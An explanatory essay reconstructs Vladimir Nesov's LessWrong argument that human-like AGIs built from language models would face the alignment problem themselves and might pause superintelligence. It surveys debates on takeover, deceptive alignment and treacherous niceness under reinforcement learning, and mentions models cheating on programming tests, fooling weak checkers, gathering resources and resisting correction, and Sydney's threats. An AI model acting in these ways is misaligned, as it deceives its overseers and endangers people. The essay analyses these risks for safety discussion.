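# Vladimir Nesov on whether human-like AGIs would face the alignment problem themselves

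## Nesov's claim and the ideas it rests on

Vladimir Nesov, a writer on the forum LessWrong, has argued that the first artificial general intelligences (AGIs) may have roughly human values if companies build them from large language models. Like humans today, those AGIs would not know how to make a far more capable AI serve their interests. Superintelligence would then threaten them for much the same reason it threatens humanity, so they might have a reason to delay it.

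Nesov has contributed for many years to LessWrong and to the Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical work on AI safety, mostly in comments. Many of the comments are about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In a comment of April 2025, collected in *All of Vladimir_Nesov's Comments + Replies*, Nesov holds that a refusal "punishes the prior decision to be unfair", which can make it worth giving up the money. Many other comments are about the computing power used for AI. On the Alignment Forum, Nesov has compared the training costs of GPT-4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. A running thread, *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, contains forecasts that models can reach about 20 trillion parameters in 2026, 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion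 in 2032.

No single text contains Nesov's whole argument about AGIs, so any full statement of it is a reconstruction. Nesov made parts of it in replies to other people, each addressing the point in dispute, and parts in a 2025 post, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, which is mainly about how much of the universe humanity will end up with. It is also unclear how confident Nesov is in each step. In the Shortform, Nesov recommends treating most ideas as "exploratory engineering rather than forecasting", which roughly means working out what could happen under given assumptions without predicting that it will.

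The argument needs a gap between AGI and superintelligence. In a footnote to the post, Nesov defines an AGI as an AI that can advance technology without limit and without essential human input, up to and including creating superintelligence. Many people use the term more loosely, for any AI that matches a person at most mental work. Humanity as a whole meets Nesov's standard, though no individual does. But an AGI in this sense need not be much smarter than the smartest humans. It would think faster, it could learn many things in parallel and merge the results into one mind, and it could easily copy itself. Nesov expects those advantages alone to transform the world.

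A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than both humans and the first AGIs. Nesov objects to using the word for "a somewhat stronger cognitive peer" of humanity. If the first AGIs were already superintelligent, there would be no period when they could anticipate superintelligence as a future danger.

### How a language model comes to voice a character

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. In the first and longest phase, pretraining, they feed the network the beginning of a document, such as a news article, a piece of code or a forum conversation. The network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. This repeats across trillions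 of words. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, compares the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete.

Predicting human text well requires more than knowing grammar. When two sisters quarrel in a novel, for example, a network will predict the next line better if something in it tracks what each sister wants, what she knows and how she talks. Pretraining therefore favours networks that can convincingly portray people, both real and invented.

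Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) base their account of AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model* on this point. They propose that pretraining gives the network a wide range of characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The forum version likens the network to an actor or an author. As evidence that the resulting character is human-like, it notes that assistants often appear to express emotions, such as frustration at a difficult task, although nobody explicitly trained them to.

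An LLM character is the person-like agent that a network voices. Some LessWrong threads call this a "simulacrum" (plural "simulacra"). The character is distinct from the network. A novelist can write a murderer without wanting anyone dead, and a network that voices a kind character may contain nothing that corresponds to kindness outside that role. Nesov's suggestion that the first AGIs might be human-like is about the characters, and the network's inner workings may still be very strange.

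A freshly pretrained network will continue almost any text in almost any voice, which makes it a poor product. Developers therefore fine-tune it. This further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often conversations in which an assistant answers well, makes one character the default.

In reinforcement learning (RL), developers give the network a task without a model answer, let it make several attempts, score them, and adjust the parameters so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. When the outcome can be checked, as in mathematics and programming, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Nesov estimates that one task might take 16 attempts of about 20,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) each, or around 300,000 tokens in all. By his estimate, a one-gigawatt data centre could generate about 300 trillion tokens in three months, enough for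 a billion tasks, at a cost of about $3 billion. In his view, pretraining gives a model general but shallow intelligence, while RL gives it deep skill in whichever narrow areas developers apply it to.

RL could also pull a character away from its human origins, because a score for getting the right answer doesn't reward resembling a person. RL can even work without human examples, as it did for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by RL alone and went from no knowledge of the game to far beyond any human player in three days. Language models start from human text, but if a way of thinking that no human would use earns a higher score, RL will strengthen it. Nesov has written that RL might turn models into "smarter alien tigers", competent engineers with no human-like gift for conceptual invention.

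It is unclear how far this goes in practice. In *The persona selection model*, the Anthropic researchers ask whether models will stay persona-like as RL grows, and how anyone would notice if another kind of agency appeared. One reader replied that this seemed especially important, and pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which developers eventually use more computing power for RL than for pretraining.

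A further condition is that the AI be human-like on reflection, meaning that it would keep broadly human values even after thinking for a long while, choosing what to learn, or retraining the network it runs on, any of which might shift its values. Philosophers call the settled state that such reconsideration might reach "reflective equilibrium". Nesov observes that developers can shape an AI's current propensities more easily than its reflective equilibrium. Those propensities determine how the AI behaves by default as long as its parameters stay frozen after training, but they may not if it keeps learning after release. Nesov warns that "AI takeover starts with AI taking over its own mind", but thinks that pretraining on human writing could leave even much later AIs with some regard for humanity.

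### The alignment problem and the classical argument

The alignment problem is how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers choose the data, the tasks and the scoring, but they do not write the goals into the network, and they cannot yet tell which goals it has by inspecting it.

In *The Problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, divides the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would still be good if a very capable AI carried it to extremes. Inner alignment means getting any chosen goal into the AI. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem and illustrates it with evolution. Natural selection favoured only reproductive success, yet humans ended up liking sweet and fatty food. That preference matched good nutrition well enough until people invented junk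 food. MIRI expects training to leave AIs with similar stand-ins for the intended goal, which may look right until the AI becomes capable enough for the difference to show.

Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of what may be called the classical argument, which holds that this problem leads to human extinction. MIRI's version starts from the premise that AI progress will not stop at the human level. Transistors can already switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and adding hardware to a computer is much easier than enlarging a brain.

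The next premise is that to finish a long project in an unpredictable world, an AI has to keep pursuing the same goal whatever gets in the way. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its tactics at once when an opponent interferes but always plays to win. This kind of persistence doesn't require human-like desire. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach if someone switches the AI off or gives it a different goal. So a capable AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and to prevent people from correcting it.

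The argument also assumes that developers cannot choose the AI's goal with any precision. It concludes that humanity would end up in a conflict over resources and control with something much more capable, lose, and die. The AI would not need to hate humans, who would only have to be in its way. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarizes the argument as saying that an AI could turn out in a great many ways, the vast majority of them incompatible with human survival. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not intervene.

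In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that they need to succeed on the "first critical try". Engineers normally learn by failing and trying again, whereas a failed attempt to align a superintelligence may leave nobody to try again. This part of the classical argument applies most directly to Nesov's claim, because it gives a reason for delay to anyone, possibly including an AI, who would have to live with a superintelligence and does not know how to align one.

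### Good values, obedience and knowing how

Discussions of "aligned AI" often run together three things that come apart in Nesov's argument.

An AI has good values if it cares about what happens to people and would act well if left to itself. It is obedient if it does what its developer or user asks, which is usually called intent alignment. An AI can have one trait without the other, since an obedient AI will help a cruel master and an AI with good values may refuse an order. Good behaviour in a test doesn't establish either trait. MIRI points out that an AI can give the answers its developers want in an ethics test without having human values, and can act docile for as long as that is convenient.

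Knowing how to give chosen values to a stronger AI is another separate matter, because it is technical knowledge. A person does not know how to build a superintelligence that will stay kind and honest just because they are kind and honest themselves, and neither would an LLM character with that person's values. The critic of Yudkowsky and Soares also separates having good values from knowing how to align a stronger AI. In the critic's hopeful scenario, people first create AI agents they can trust, comparable to the most trustworthy and competent humans alive, and then direct those agents to solve the alignment problems that would remain even if the first step succeeded completely.

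Nesov calls the task in that second step superalignment. A footnote to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* defines it as aligning superintelligence with the interests of weaker beings that already exist, "such as humanity or the first AGIs". The AGIs could therefore be harmed if superalignment fails, though they might also be the ones to solve it. Nesov adds that superalignment is more about values than obedience, because weaker beings are unreliable and their instructions make a poor foundation.

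Building a superintelligence doesn't require solving superalignment first. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AIs build more capable AIs, which then do the same, and this process could produce a superintelligence by trial and error. Nesov remarks that evolution produced human minds without understanding them, and that "a parent doesn't need to be an AI researcher to make a child". In the usual picture, AGI sets off RSI, and superintelligence follows soon after. Nesov's recent notes also describe a slower "prosaic RSI", in which language models build their own successors by routine methods, possibly for years, before some breakthrough leads to superintelligence.

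Competition could keep either process going against everyone's wishes. LessWrong users use "Moloch" as shorthand for competitive pressure that pushes all parties towards a result none of them wants. An AI company that would rather wait may build the next system anyway because it expects a rival to do so, and AGIs that work for competing companies could be in the same position. An AGI-led pause, in which AGIs bring about or enforce a lasting halt to building superintelligence, would be a way out. Nesov thinks AGIs might want one because they would share the risk.

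Such a pause would not necessarily leave humans in charge. The title of Nesov's post refers to permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but gets only a tiny share of the resources of the reachable universe. Nesov estimates that the reachable universe contains about four billion galaxies. Life within humanity's share could be very good, as good as a superintelligence can make it with so little matter. But people could not grow as far, and their civilisation could not last as long, because both ultimately depend on how much matter is available for computation.

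## Early comments on why the first AGIs might be human-like and spare humanity

An early version of Nesov's argument appears in an exchange with Quetzal_Rainbow, a LessWrong user who was defending the classical view. The exchange is on Quetzal_Rainbow's shortform page, a running thread of brief notes, and probably dates from 2023. The thread runs roughly from newest to oldest, and the note that started the exchange is near the bottom, well below a remark about GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024. Nesov also calls LLM characters "simulacra", a usage that caught on at LessWrong in late 2022, which suggests the exchange is no older than that.

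The note is about consequentialism, which here means choosing actions for their results. Quetzal_Rainbow grants that a superintelligence might not always rank outcomes as consistently as a textbook utilitarian would, but says that even one only as coherent as a human would kill everyone if it was unaligned. Quetzal_Rainbow also thinks it would be very hard to build a general system that is less consequentialist than a human.

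Nesov replied that this "depends on what kind of 'unaligned' is more likely". AGIs descended from language models could be a kind of people, similar to humans. If they managed to align the more advanced AGIs they built, their values would decide whether humanity survived. Nesov thought survival very plausible even if these AGIs were unaligned in the sense of taking most of the reachable universe for themselves.

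One commenter agreed that LLM characters had a better chance of being human-like, but doubted they would be human-like enough to guarantee anyone's survival. Nesov offered no guarantee, but argued that letting humanity live would be "trivially cheap and safe", so even a little motivation to do it would probably be enough. In the classical argument, people survive only if an AI's goals fall within a tiny range. If Nesov is right about how easy it would be to spare humanity, that range is much larger, because it includes any goals that include slight regard for the people who already exist.

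Nesov named three ways this could fail. Developers could fine-tune the models into "utter alienness" before they became AGIs. The models could already be alien underneath, in a way that would become apparent on reflection. Or the AGIs could botch the next generation even worse than humans are botching the current one, since they could have good values without knowing how to align it.

### Behaviour, reflection and deception

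Nesov doubted that the models were secretly alien, arguing that "behavior screens off implementation details". If you know how a system behaves, you learn nothing more about its effects on the world by studying its inner workings. A commenter objected that this holds only for inputs resembling the training data. On other inputs, a model sometimes falls into a repetition trap, where repeating the same words becomes the most probable continuation and it writes in a way no human would. The commenter added that behaviour reveals some inner workings better than others, since a model that answers arithmetic problems must be doing arithmetic somewhere, but a model can talk convincingly about emotions without feeling any.

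Nesov argued that language models' capabilities lie in their outputs, because that is how they affect the world, and that "if behavior is fine (the big assumption), the alien implementation doesn't matter". Nesov rejected the picture of a hidden alien optimizer with its own capabilities that eventually comes out of hiding. This left open whether the behaviour would be fine. Nesov suggested that LLM characters could repair some of the oddities themselves by working together in large organisations to prepare better training data.

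The characters would not need a closely human psychology either. They would decide what to do with humanity by talking, perhaps at enormous length, and Nesov saw no particular reason to expect the talk to be very alien. Their emotions would only have to work similarly enough to produce similar decisions. "Just don't instantiate literally Voldemort," Nesov wrote, referring to the Harry Potter villain. Avoiding such a character may be harder than it sounds, because training data contains a lot of fiction, including stories with villains. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, made death threats against users although nobody had asked for a villain.

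Another objection in the thread was that it is hard to say anything about what a language model would value on reflection. Reflection in current models might settle at any of an enormous number of points, and developers who push a model towards usefulness could easily push it to the wrong one. Even a near miss could mean death or something worse. Nesov answered that "reflection" here meant the characters writing data to retrain their own models, to gain skills or to stop getting confused by unfamiliar prompts. The characters would already be AGIs, though perhaps without reliable professional skills. Part of the purpose would be to preserve their human-like behaviour, so the process should tend to do so. Nesov counted damage from developers' own optimization as a separate danger, which he classed as fine-tuning into alienness.

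This reply works only if the characters control their own retraining and can tell when it is going wrong. In another note on the same shortform page, Quetzal_Rainbow gives a reason to doubt the second condition. The note distinguishes regular reflection, which converges on the same values whatever route it takes, from chaotic reflection, in which an agent that has learned many rules, including rules about rules, finds them unsatisfactory and tries to generalise them into something coherent. Much human moral thinking seems to work this way. A faithful copy of human reflection might therefore still arrive at strange values, even if each step seems reasonable to the character taking it.

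In the last objection of the exchange, a commenter said that Nesov's view held only if one dismissed deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well until it no longer has to. One also had to assume that the AI was not "spinning up a second optimizer", a further search process with its own goals. Nesov took this to mean that the characters might mishandle their own alignment problem, and agreed: "that's an issue, hence I made it an explicit assumption". His reply covers an optimizer the characters build but not deception by the characters themselves, which would be another way for the big assumption about behaviour to be false.

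### The price of sparing humanity

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov restated the argument that sparing humanity would take few resources, starting from how humans treat animals. Where people care about preservation, the species that still face extinction are those that are expensive to preserve. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of a process that people profit from. A technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no reason to exploit them, and it could keep them alive and well with very few resources. It would only need to care about them slightly, as humans would probably care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. If such a civilisation already existed, and saving it was completely safe and took almost no resources, most people wouldn't want it to die out.

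If each of the four billion or so reachable galaxies has 100 billion stars, the Sun is one star in 400 billion billion. An AI would need very little regard for humans to choose their survival over one more star for its other projects, though an AI with no regard for them would still take the star.

One reader called this a "very fragile equilibrium", in which slightly less regard for humanity would mean extinction and slightly more would give humans real power. That seems too strong, because an AI could value humanity at anything from one star to a thousandth of the reachable universe, a range of more than 17 orders of magnitude, and humanity would survive with almost nothing. It is harder to say whether the AI's regard would fall in that range or be zero.

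Another reader raised an analogy of Yudkowsky's. Suppose an AI builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds the Sun and captures its light. Earth receives about half a billionth of that light, which corresponds to about two dollars of a $4 billion fortune. Yet billionaires don't give two dollars to every stranger who wants it. The reader admitted that rich people sometimes pay for things of general value, as when Jeff Bezos had rocket engines from Apollo 11 raised from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. But the beneficiaries don't choose the gift, and an AI's gift to humanity might be storage space for brain scans. The reader also cited indigenous peoples and extinct species as evidence that wanting something a little is often not enough to make it happen.

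Nesov replied that a billionaire faces countless similar requests and could not afford to grant them all. He argued that humanity stands out as a cause because there is only one, and that preserving it is within an AI's means. Another commenter added that people already spend something on endangered species and historical objects, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be plenty. The first reader was not convinced, because a superintelligence might regard all of humanity as a billionaire regards one individual.

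At that point Nesov, who still gives extinction a 20 percent chance, conceded that "minimal alignment is a necessary premise". The argument that superintelligences would spare humanity because doing so takes few resources works only if humanity matters at least somewhat to the ones that end up in charge. Nesov expects it to matter because language models start from human text, companies train chatbots on human preferences, and the first AGIs may need nothing fundamentally different. These are reasons to think the first AGIs will be human-like, so the argument depends on that premise.

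Being human-like may not be enough either. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, describes its author's seemingly kind college friend, who said that, given the option, he would kill everyone alive and replace them with computing matter "optimized to experience maximum pleasure". The friend had human values and had reflected on them. Even if sparing people took few resources, he would still have objected, because he didn't want the matter used for anything else.

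Leaving Earth alone might also mean a greater short-term loss for a superintelligence than the number of stars available elsewhere would suggest. One reader worried that a superintelligence in a hurry could find it most efficient to turn the whole biosphere into computers. Nesov agreed that speed has value, since the expansion of the universe carries about one galaxy out of reach every few years. The option requiring the fewest resources might be to digitise everyone and restore them later. A superintelligence willing to devote even less to humanity could skip that step and eventually recreate humanity from genetic data and Internet archives, with AGIs posing as humans to start the new society. Nesov wrote that this "kills the presently living humans, but preserves the future of humanity," so "sparing humanity", in the weakest sense the argument supports, is compatible with the death of everyone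 now alive.

Sparing humanity also has to be safe for the AI. *But why would the AI kill us?*, another LessWrong essay, disputes that it would be, because people left alive might build a rival superintelligence. The essay argues that taking people apart for materials sounds much easier than running a surveillance system that could catch every attempt while they tried to subvert it. Nesov answered in 2025 that a superintelligence could host humanity in a way that gives people no direct access to the physical world, and so no means of doing harm. That would take an overwhelming advantage, which Nesov doesn't expect the first AGIs to have. Humans could still be dangerous to them during that early period, so the octopus comparison, which specifies complete safety, would not yet apply.

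### Reinforcement learning and the human-like character

The argument depends on the characters having some regard for people, so it matters whether they keep it as developers add more reinforcement learning. Participants in this debate have relied mainly on theory and their own experience with the models. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AGI safe, gives one of the more detailed accounts in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025).

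Byrnes thinks that today's language models are mostly nice, and that it is implausible that their niceness is a front. They get nearly all their abilities from imitation. When a model does something skilful, "99%" of the explanation is that a human would have produced the same output in similar circumstances. In an invented example, an untrained network produces a correct proof of a hard theorem with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises that to 0.1 percent, training on human or AI feedback to 1 percent, and RL with verifiable rewards to 30 percent. Pretraining therefore supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten. The later stages mostly select among patterns that the network already has.

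RL may also leave much of the character intact for technical reasons. Training on feedback uses far less computing power than pretraining, and developers sometimes add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. RL with verifiable rewards uses more, but Byrnes thinks most of it goes into generating attempts, with relatively few changes to the parameters. His later essay, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), cites three 2025 papers, by Karan and Du, Venhoff and colleagues, and Yue and colleagues, as playing down the role of this kind of RL. The essay uses them to support a claim about where abilities come from, so they bear only indirectly on values. One reader objected that RL makes up a growing share of training, which could soon make such results obsolete.

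A little selection can still change which character dominates. In the invented example, the stages after pretraining make the correct proof 300 times more likely. If one in 300 pretrained characters was ruthless, and ruthlessness improved scores by the same factor, training would make that character about as likely as all the others combined.

Byrnes has a similar worry, and divides a model's behaviour into three kinds: lasting niceness, niceness that turns into betrayal when an opportunity comes, and incoherent or grumpy behaviour. After pretraining, lasting niceness is far more common than the treacherous kind, because people who write kindly on the Internet don't usually turn into callous backstabbers when circumstances change. Training on human feedback removes most of the incoherent behaviour, but the ratio of lasting to treacherous niceness stays about the same because the two look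 identical to the person scoring them. RL with verifiable rewards then selects for success by any means, which Byrnes expects to favour treachery. Byrnes describes this as an exchange rate, since developers gain competence but make the ratio worse. Better training tasks could improve the rate, since some early ones had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, but Byrnes doesn't know whether developers can ever gain competence this way without worsening the ratio.

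The evidence on both sides is anecdotal. Byrnes cites experienced users who report that reasoning models lie and cheat more than the previous generation. Quetzal_Rainbow noticed in 2025 that the Claude 4 models rushed to make up plausible answers to mathematical questions, while the earlier Sonnet 3.7 had explored interesting approaches before making a mistake, and remarked that making things up would be a good strategy for fooling a weak automatic checker. On the other side, the critic of Yudkowsky and Soares tried to throw Claude off with tricky ethical dilemmas and found its answers "remarkably similar to what a trustworthy human would say". A commenter replied that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks.

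This evidence is inconclusive for Nesov's purposes. Good answers to dilemmas don't establish good values, but cheating on a programming test isn't especially alien, and many people who have cheated in an exam would still object to the extinction of octopuses. Nesov's argument only requires the characters to keep a minimal regard for others, which is much less than honesty at work. The reports of cheating would matter more if they showed that RL was also weakening that regard, but they don't show this directly.

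Quetzal_Rainbow is more pessimistic than Nesov but has described a way for the regard to survive. Quetzal_Rainbow wrote that if AGI arrives without major changes in technology, humanity's most likely route to survival is that human brains and language models turn out to represent concepts in largely the same way. Alien patterns of thought might then add to a model's reasoning without becoming the main part of it.

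### Byrnes's expectation of a different kind of AGI

Byrnes mainly objects that powerful AGI will probably not be a language model. He expects it to be "brain-like", meaning it will use the same algorithmic tricks that let humans invent language and science from nothing. The most similar existing system would be MuZero, a game-playing program that is trained by reinforcement learning and plans with a model of its environment.

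Such an AI would not learn to act by imitating. Pretraining turns what a language model observes directly into what it does, but brains don't work that way. In Byrnes's example, someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if they already want some. Most people also feel some pull to fit in, which Byrnes attributes to innate social instincts. An AI without those instincts could understand people perfectly and still care about them no more than a hunter cares about a deer. Developers would have to write something like social instincts into its reward function, the code that scores its behaviour, which nobody yet knows how to do.

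If Byrnes is right, Nesov's reasons for expecting human-like AGIs don't apply, because there would be no pretrained human character to preserve. Byrnes also argues that sticking with language models would not avoid the problem. In his view, models that keep relying on imitation will never get far beyond what humans have written, and another kind of AI will overtake them. If someone modifies them to go further, he says, the new abilities will have to come from consequentialism, which he thinks is ruthless by default.

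To explain why, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years and then looking for new sciences inside. If the models kept whatever new ideas seemed right, errors would pile up, so they would have to select ideas by their results. Over the centuries, that selection would dilute the influence of pretraining. This also challenges Nesov's account of reflection, since the characters in the box would be retraining themselves.

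A commenter pointed out that humans also judged ideas by results without becoming ruthless, and that they had social instincts throughout. If a language model has picked up something like those instincts through imitation, perhaps it could use them to guide its own learning. The commenter also wondered whether people who forgot everything after an hour could still invent new sciences by taking obsessive notes, as a model with an external memory might. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between. The commenter was defending the optimists' view, but thought that developers would probably make the models ruthless by accident, even though they could probably supply the missing ability with RL and better memory.

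Byrnes's doubt about how far language models can go may have become harder to maintain. OpenAI claims that one of its internal models has disproved the exponential time hypothesis, according to a later entry on Quetzal_Rainbow's page (*OpenAI claims that their internal model proved Exponential Time Hypothesis false*). The hypothesis, which computer scientists had long used as a working assumption, holds that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Anthropic might have disproved it independently, since a shared folder of researchers' notes on the result also holds a paper from that company. A single proof is much less than a thousand years of science in a sealed box. But if OpenAI's claim is right, a modified language model is a more likely route to AGI than Byrnes supposed, so it matters more whether such a model could learn from results and keep its human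 character.

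## Early comments on a second chance at the same problem

Nesov argued in three LessWrong threads that even if the first AGIs are human-like and care somewhat about people, they could still cause human extinction by building a successor that doesn't. The threads all seem to date from early 2023. One mentions Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a new release, another describes ChatGPT as a recent surprise, and in the third a commenter uses GPT-3 as an example of a language model.

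### Being aligned and solving alignment

In the Bing-era thread, one commenter expected AIs to follow the logic of stories, so people who understand stories could get the ruling AIs to treat them as protagonists. The commenter wanted talented writers to write a lot of fiction about kind AGIs to improve the odds. Nesov thought such tricks would soon be irrelevant, because AGIs that think much faster than people would settle the important questions too quickly for any human to keep up. Someone asked whether this meant an LLM character would already have solved alignment or destroyed the world by the time anyone noticed.

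Nesov answered that solving alignment "is not the same and much harder than being aligned". An AI is aligned if it has good values. Solving alignment means ensuring that no AI anyone builds later ever causes a global catastrophe through bad goals. Nesov thought human-like AGIs were "probably aligned", at least until they changed their own design too much or gave in to tendencies peculiar to language models, but that their existence alone would bring nobody closer to solving alignment.

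Some invented numbers illustrate how much harder the second task is. Suppose each generation of AIs builds the next, and each has a 90 percent chance of turning out well. The chance that ten in a row turn out well is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and it falls with each further generation. A solution to the alignment problem would stop the decline because each generation could then build the next one safely, whereas good values in the first generation only provide a good starting point.

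Nesov calls this danger "transitive", since it passes from the first AGIs to whatever they or their successors build. Nesov says language models are progress towards alignment in the way that dodging a brick is progress towards making good soup. The cook has to stay alive to make soup, but dodging the brick doesn't make any. Nesov adds that if the AGIs have only a small chance of solving alignment, starting with them might not even postpone the end, and is not much better than starting with a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI that cares only about making paperclips.

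A commenter in another thread, about whether LessWrong might be completely wrong on AI, suggested that safety could be transitive too. People would presumably build AGIs by machine learning because that was safe, and for the same reason the AGIs would refuse to build an unsafe kind. Nesov had already granted that standard methods would probably produce language-model AGIs that don't cause extinction, but saw nothing in how humanity develops AI that would ensure the safe kind came first. In Nesov's view, language models were plausibly aligned only because they imitate humans, and the other approaches competing to produce the first AGI had no hope of being safe.

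Language models had an advantage in that competition because they could use human faculties without reinventing them. Nesov expected this to help in reaching AGI, a threshold humans have already crossed, but not in going beyond it. Developers, including AGIs, who want more capable systems might then have to give up what made the first AGIs plausibly safe. Byrnes also expects imitation to stop helping, but he expects this to happen before AGI, in which case human-like AGIs would never get a chance to work on the alignment problem.

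The competition between approaches also made Nesov unsure whether humans should try to slow AI down. More time would help alignment theory, but it would also help developers of less alignable systems, such as those that use RL with a model of their environment. These systems might overtake language models during the delay, so Nesov considered the benefits of regulating computing power unclear. This doubt concerns delay before the first AGI. Once human-like AGIs exist, a delay can no longer allow another kind of system to become the first AGI, although it would still have to cover every other approach.

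Other participants had more hope for language models. One, who works on human and animal minds, argued that people learn ethics by interacting with others, and that ordinary users can now teach an AI the same way, by rewarding good behaviour and pointing out bad behaviour. That would help make a model aligned, which Nesov already thought likely. The commenter also said that people could work through the alignment problem with ChatGPT as a partner. This answers Nesov more directly, because the model would be contributing to the research, though it would still have to contribute fast enough.

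### Thinking speed and competition

Nesov's hope for the AGIs rested mainly on their speed. Humans might have too little time left to do anything about alignment, but AGIs that think much faster could do a lot of work in the same period. They might also want a solution that humans would welcome. Nesov thought that by the time AGIs could upload people (transfer human minds to computers), they would probably have started a process that would either solve alignment or destroy the world. They could destroy it by building misaligned successors or by turning into them.

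It would be safer for the AGIs to first build computers the size of the Moon, spend millions of subjective years on alignment theory, and only then create anything smarter than themselves. Nesov thought competition would prevent this, because "Moloch doesn't wait for things to happen in a sane order". Aligned AGIs would be under the same pressure as humans, so they would have to solve alignment before they had that much time.

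Speed alone might not help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that alignment would take researchers 60 years at human speed and superintelligence would take 10. Humans would then build superintelligence 50 years before they could align it. AGIs that think 100 times faster could solve alignment in about seven months, but if capabilities research speeds up equally, superintelligence arrives in about five weeks, which is still 50 years too early in the AGIs' subjective time.

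Speed would help if it benefited alignment more than capabilities. In this example, alignment needs six times as much work, so its speed-up would have to be more than six times as large. That could happen if progress on capabilities had to wait for new data centres or long training runs. If such waits limited the speed-up in capabilities to a factor of 10, superintelligence would take a year, and the AGIs would solve alignment with about five months to spare. Nesov's remarks suggest otherwise, since they describe progress in software as faster than work in the physical world and predict that successors a few steps removed from the first AGIs will arrive before anyone takes the world apart for materials.

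Speed also changes how long an agreement to wait would have to last. Humans in the example would have to hold off for 60 years, through many changes of government, while the AGIs would need only about seven months. Slow-thinking humans could do little to break the agreement in that time. For the AGIs, though, it would still last 60 years, and any of them could spend those years looking for a way to cheat. Thinking faster doesn't by itself make the AGIs more trustworthy, so their prospects depend mainly on whether they can coordinate.

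The person who asked about LLM characters solving alignment thought the explanation made some sense, but said it "still sounds like a vague hope". They pictured something closer to an alien civilisation that grows up around trying to decipher an oracle, and concluded that nobody could say how it would turn out. The criticism is fair, because Nesov had not explained how the AGIs would get competitors to wait. In the thread on whether LessWrong is wrong, Nesov admitted that there was no sign that AGIs would be much better placed than humans to delay dangerous research. The upheaval caused by much faster thinking would probably give them a chance to set up such a delay, but Nesov didn't say how they would do it there either.

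### Coordination before more alien AGIs

Nesov said more about what success would look like in a thread called *What fact that you know is true but most people aren't ready*, where "know" meant being very confident. He answered that AGIs made from language models would likely be "a people" and would run the world at least briefly. Their long-term problem would be to escape competitive pressure better than humans have, and to get enough subjective time to work out alignment before more alien AGIs made them irrelevant.

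Nesov suggested that the best outcome might be for human-like AGIs to build a "dath ilan" before they developed any other kind of AGI. Dath ilan is Yudkowsky's fictional world, whose inhabitants are far better than real people at acting together for the common good. Nesov wanted coordination that would last, because the AGIs would face the same danger again after a brief truce. His suggestion is an early form of the AGI-led pause.

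Nesov said this might be a second chance to deal with AI risk, but "not much different from the first one that the original humans already squandered". One reader replied that AGIs based on language models would be just as vulnerable as humans to a dangerous kind of AI trained by RL. Nesov agreed, and said that human-like AGIs would help with long-term risk only by providing this second chance, and that there would probably not be a third.

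Nesov wrote that the classical arguments mostly did not apply to imitations of humans, but he wasn't rebutting Yudkowsky. He wrote that the arguments still applied to other AIs, including any that the imitations might build. If the imitations turned out to be alien on reflection, the arguments would apply to them too and there would be no second chance.

The reader who raised the danger of RL also suggested teaching current AIs to think about how to protect both humanity and themselves from mistakes in the next generation. That might make AGIs take the problem seriously sooner than humans did. But many human researchers already take it seriously and work for companies that keep racing, so the AGIs would need some way to act together on their concern.

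### Whether an LLM character can be a person

In the same answer, Nesov said that the more immediate task of alignment, in the few years left before AGI, was to make sure that the AGIs did not suffer inhumane treatment. Nesov thought many proposed alignment methods would become inhumane as models approached AGI, and that the better measures looked more like work on capabilities.

The main example was control over training. A developer can run many instances of one character at once, start an instance for a single task and then discard its memories, or combine what several instances have learned. Nesov considered it inhumane to leave every instance unable to make competent decisions about these things, or about how learning changes the model, once it is technically possible to give instances that ability. He thought it might also be inhumane to develop several competent characters in one model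 without their consent.

These demands assume that a character can be a person. Nesov thought language models could already run such a character, or would be able to once they could handle more text at a time. They still lacked a kind of training that would turn a character into a particular agent, aware of its situation and able to plan its own learning. Nesov hoped developers would not teach such a character that being a language model meant it had no emotions, because that didn't follow and risked giving the character an alien psychology. A model assigned the role of a real person would produce a new person with some things in common with the original, not a copy.

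A sceptic asked whether characters in novels counted as well, insisting that Arthur Conan Doyle was a person and Sherlock Holmes was only a character. Nesov replied "Not yet!" and explained that no AGI currently acted competently on Holmes's will, but that Holmes would exist as an actual person if one ever did. The sceptic was not persuaded and called language models "one trick ponies" that were nowhere near AGI.

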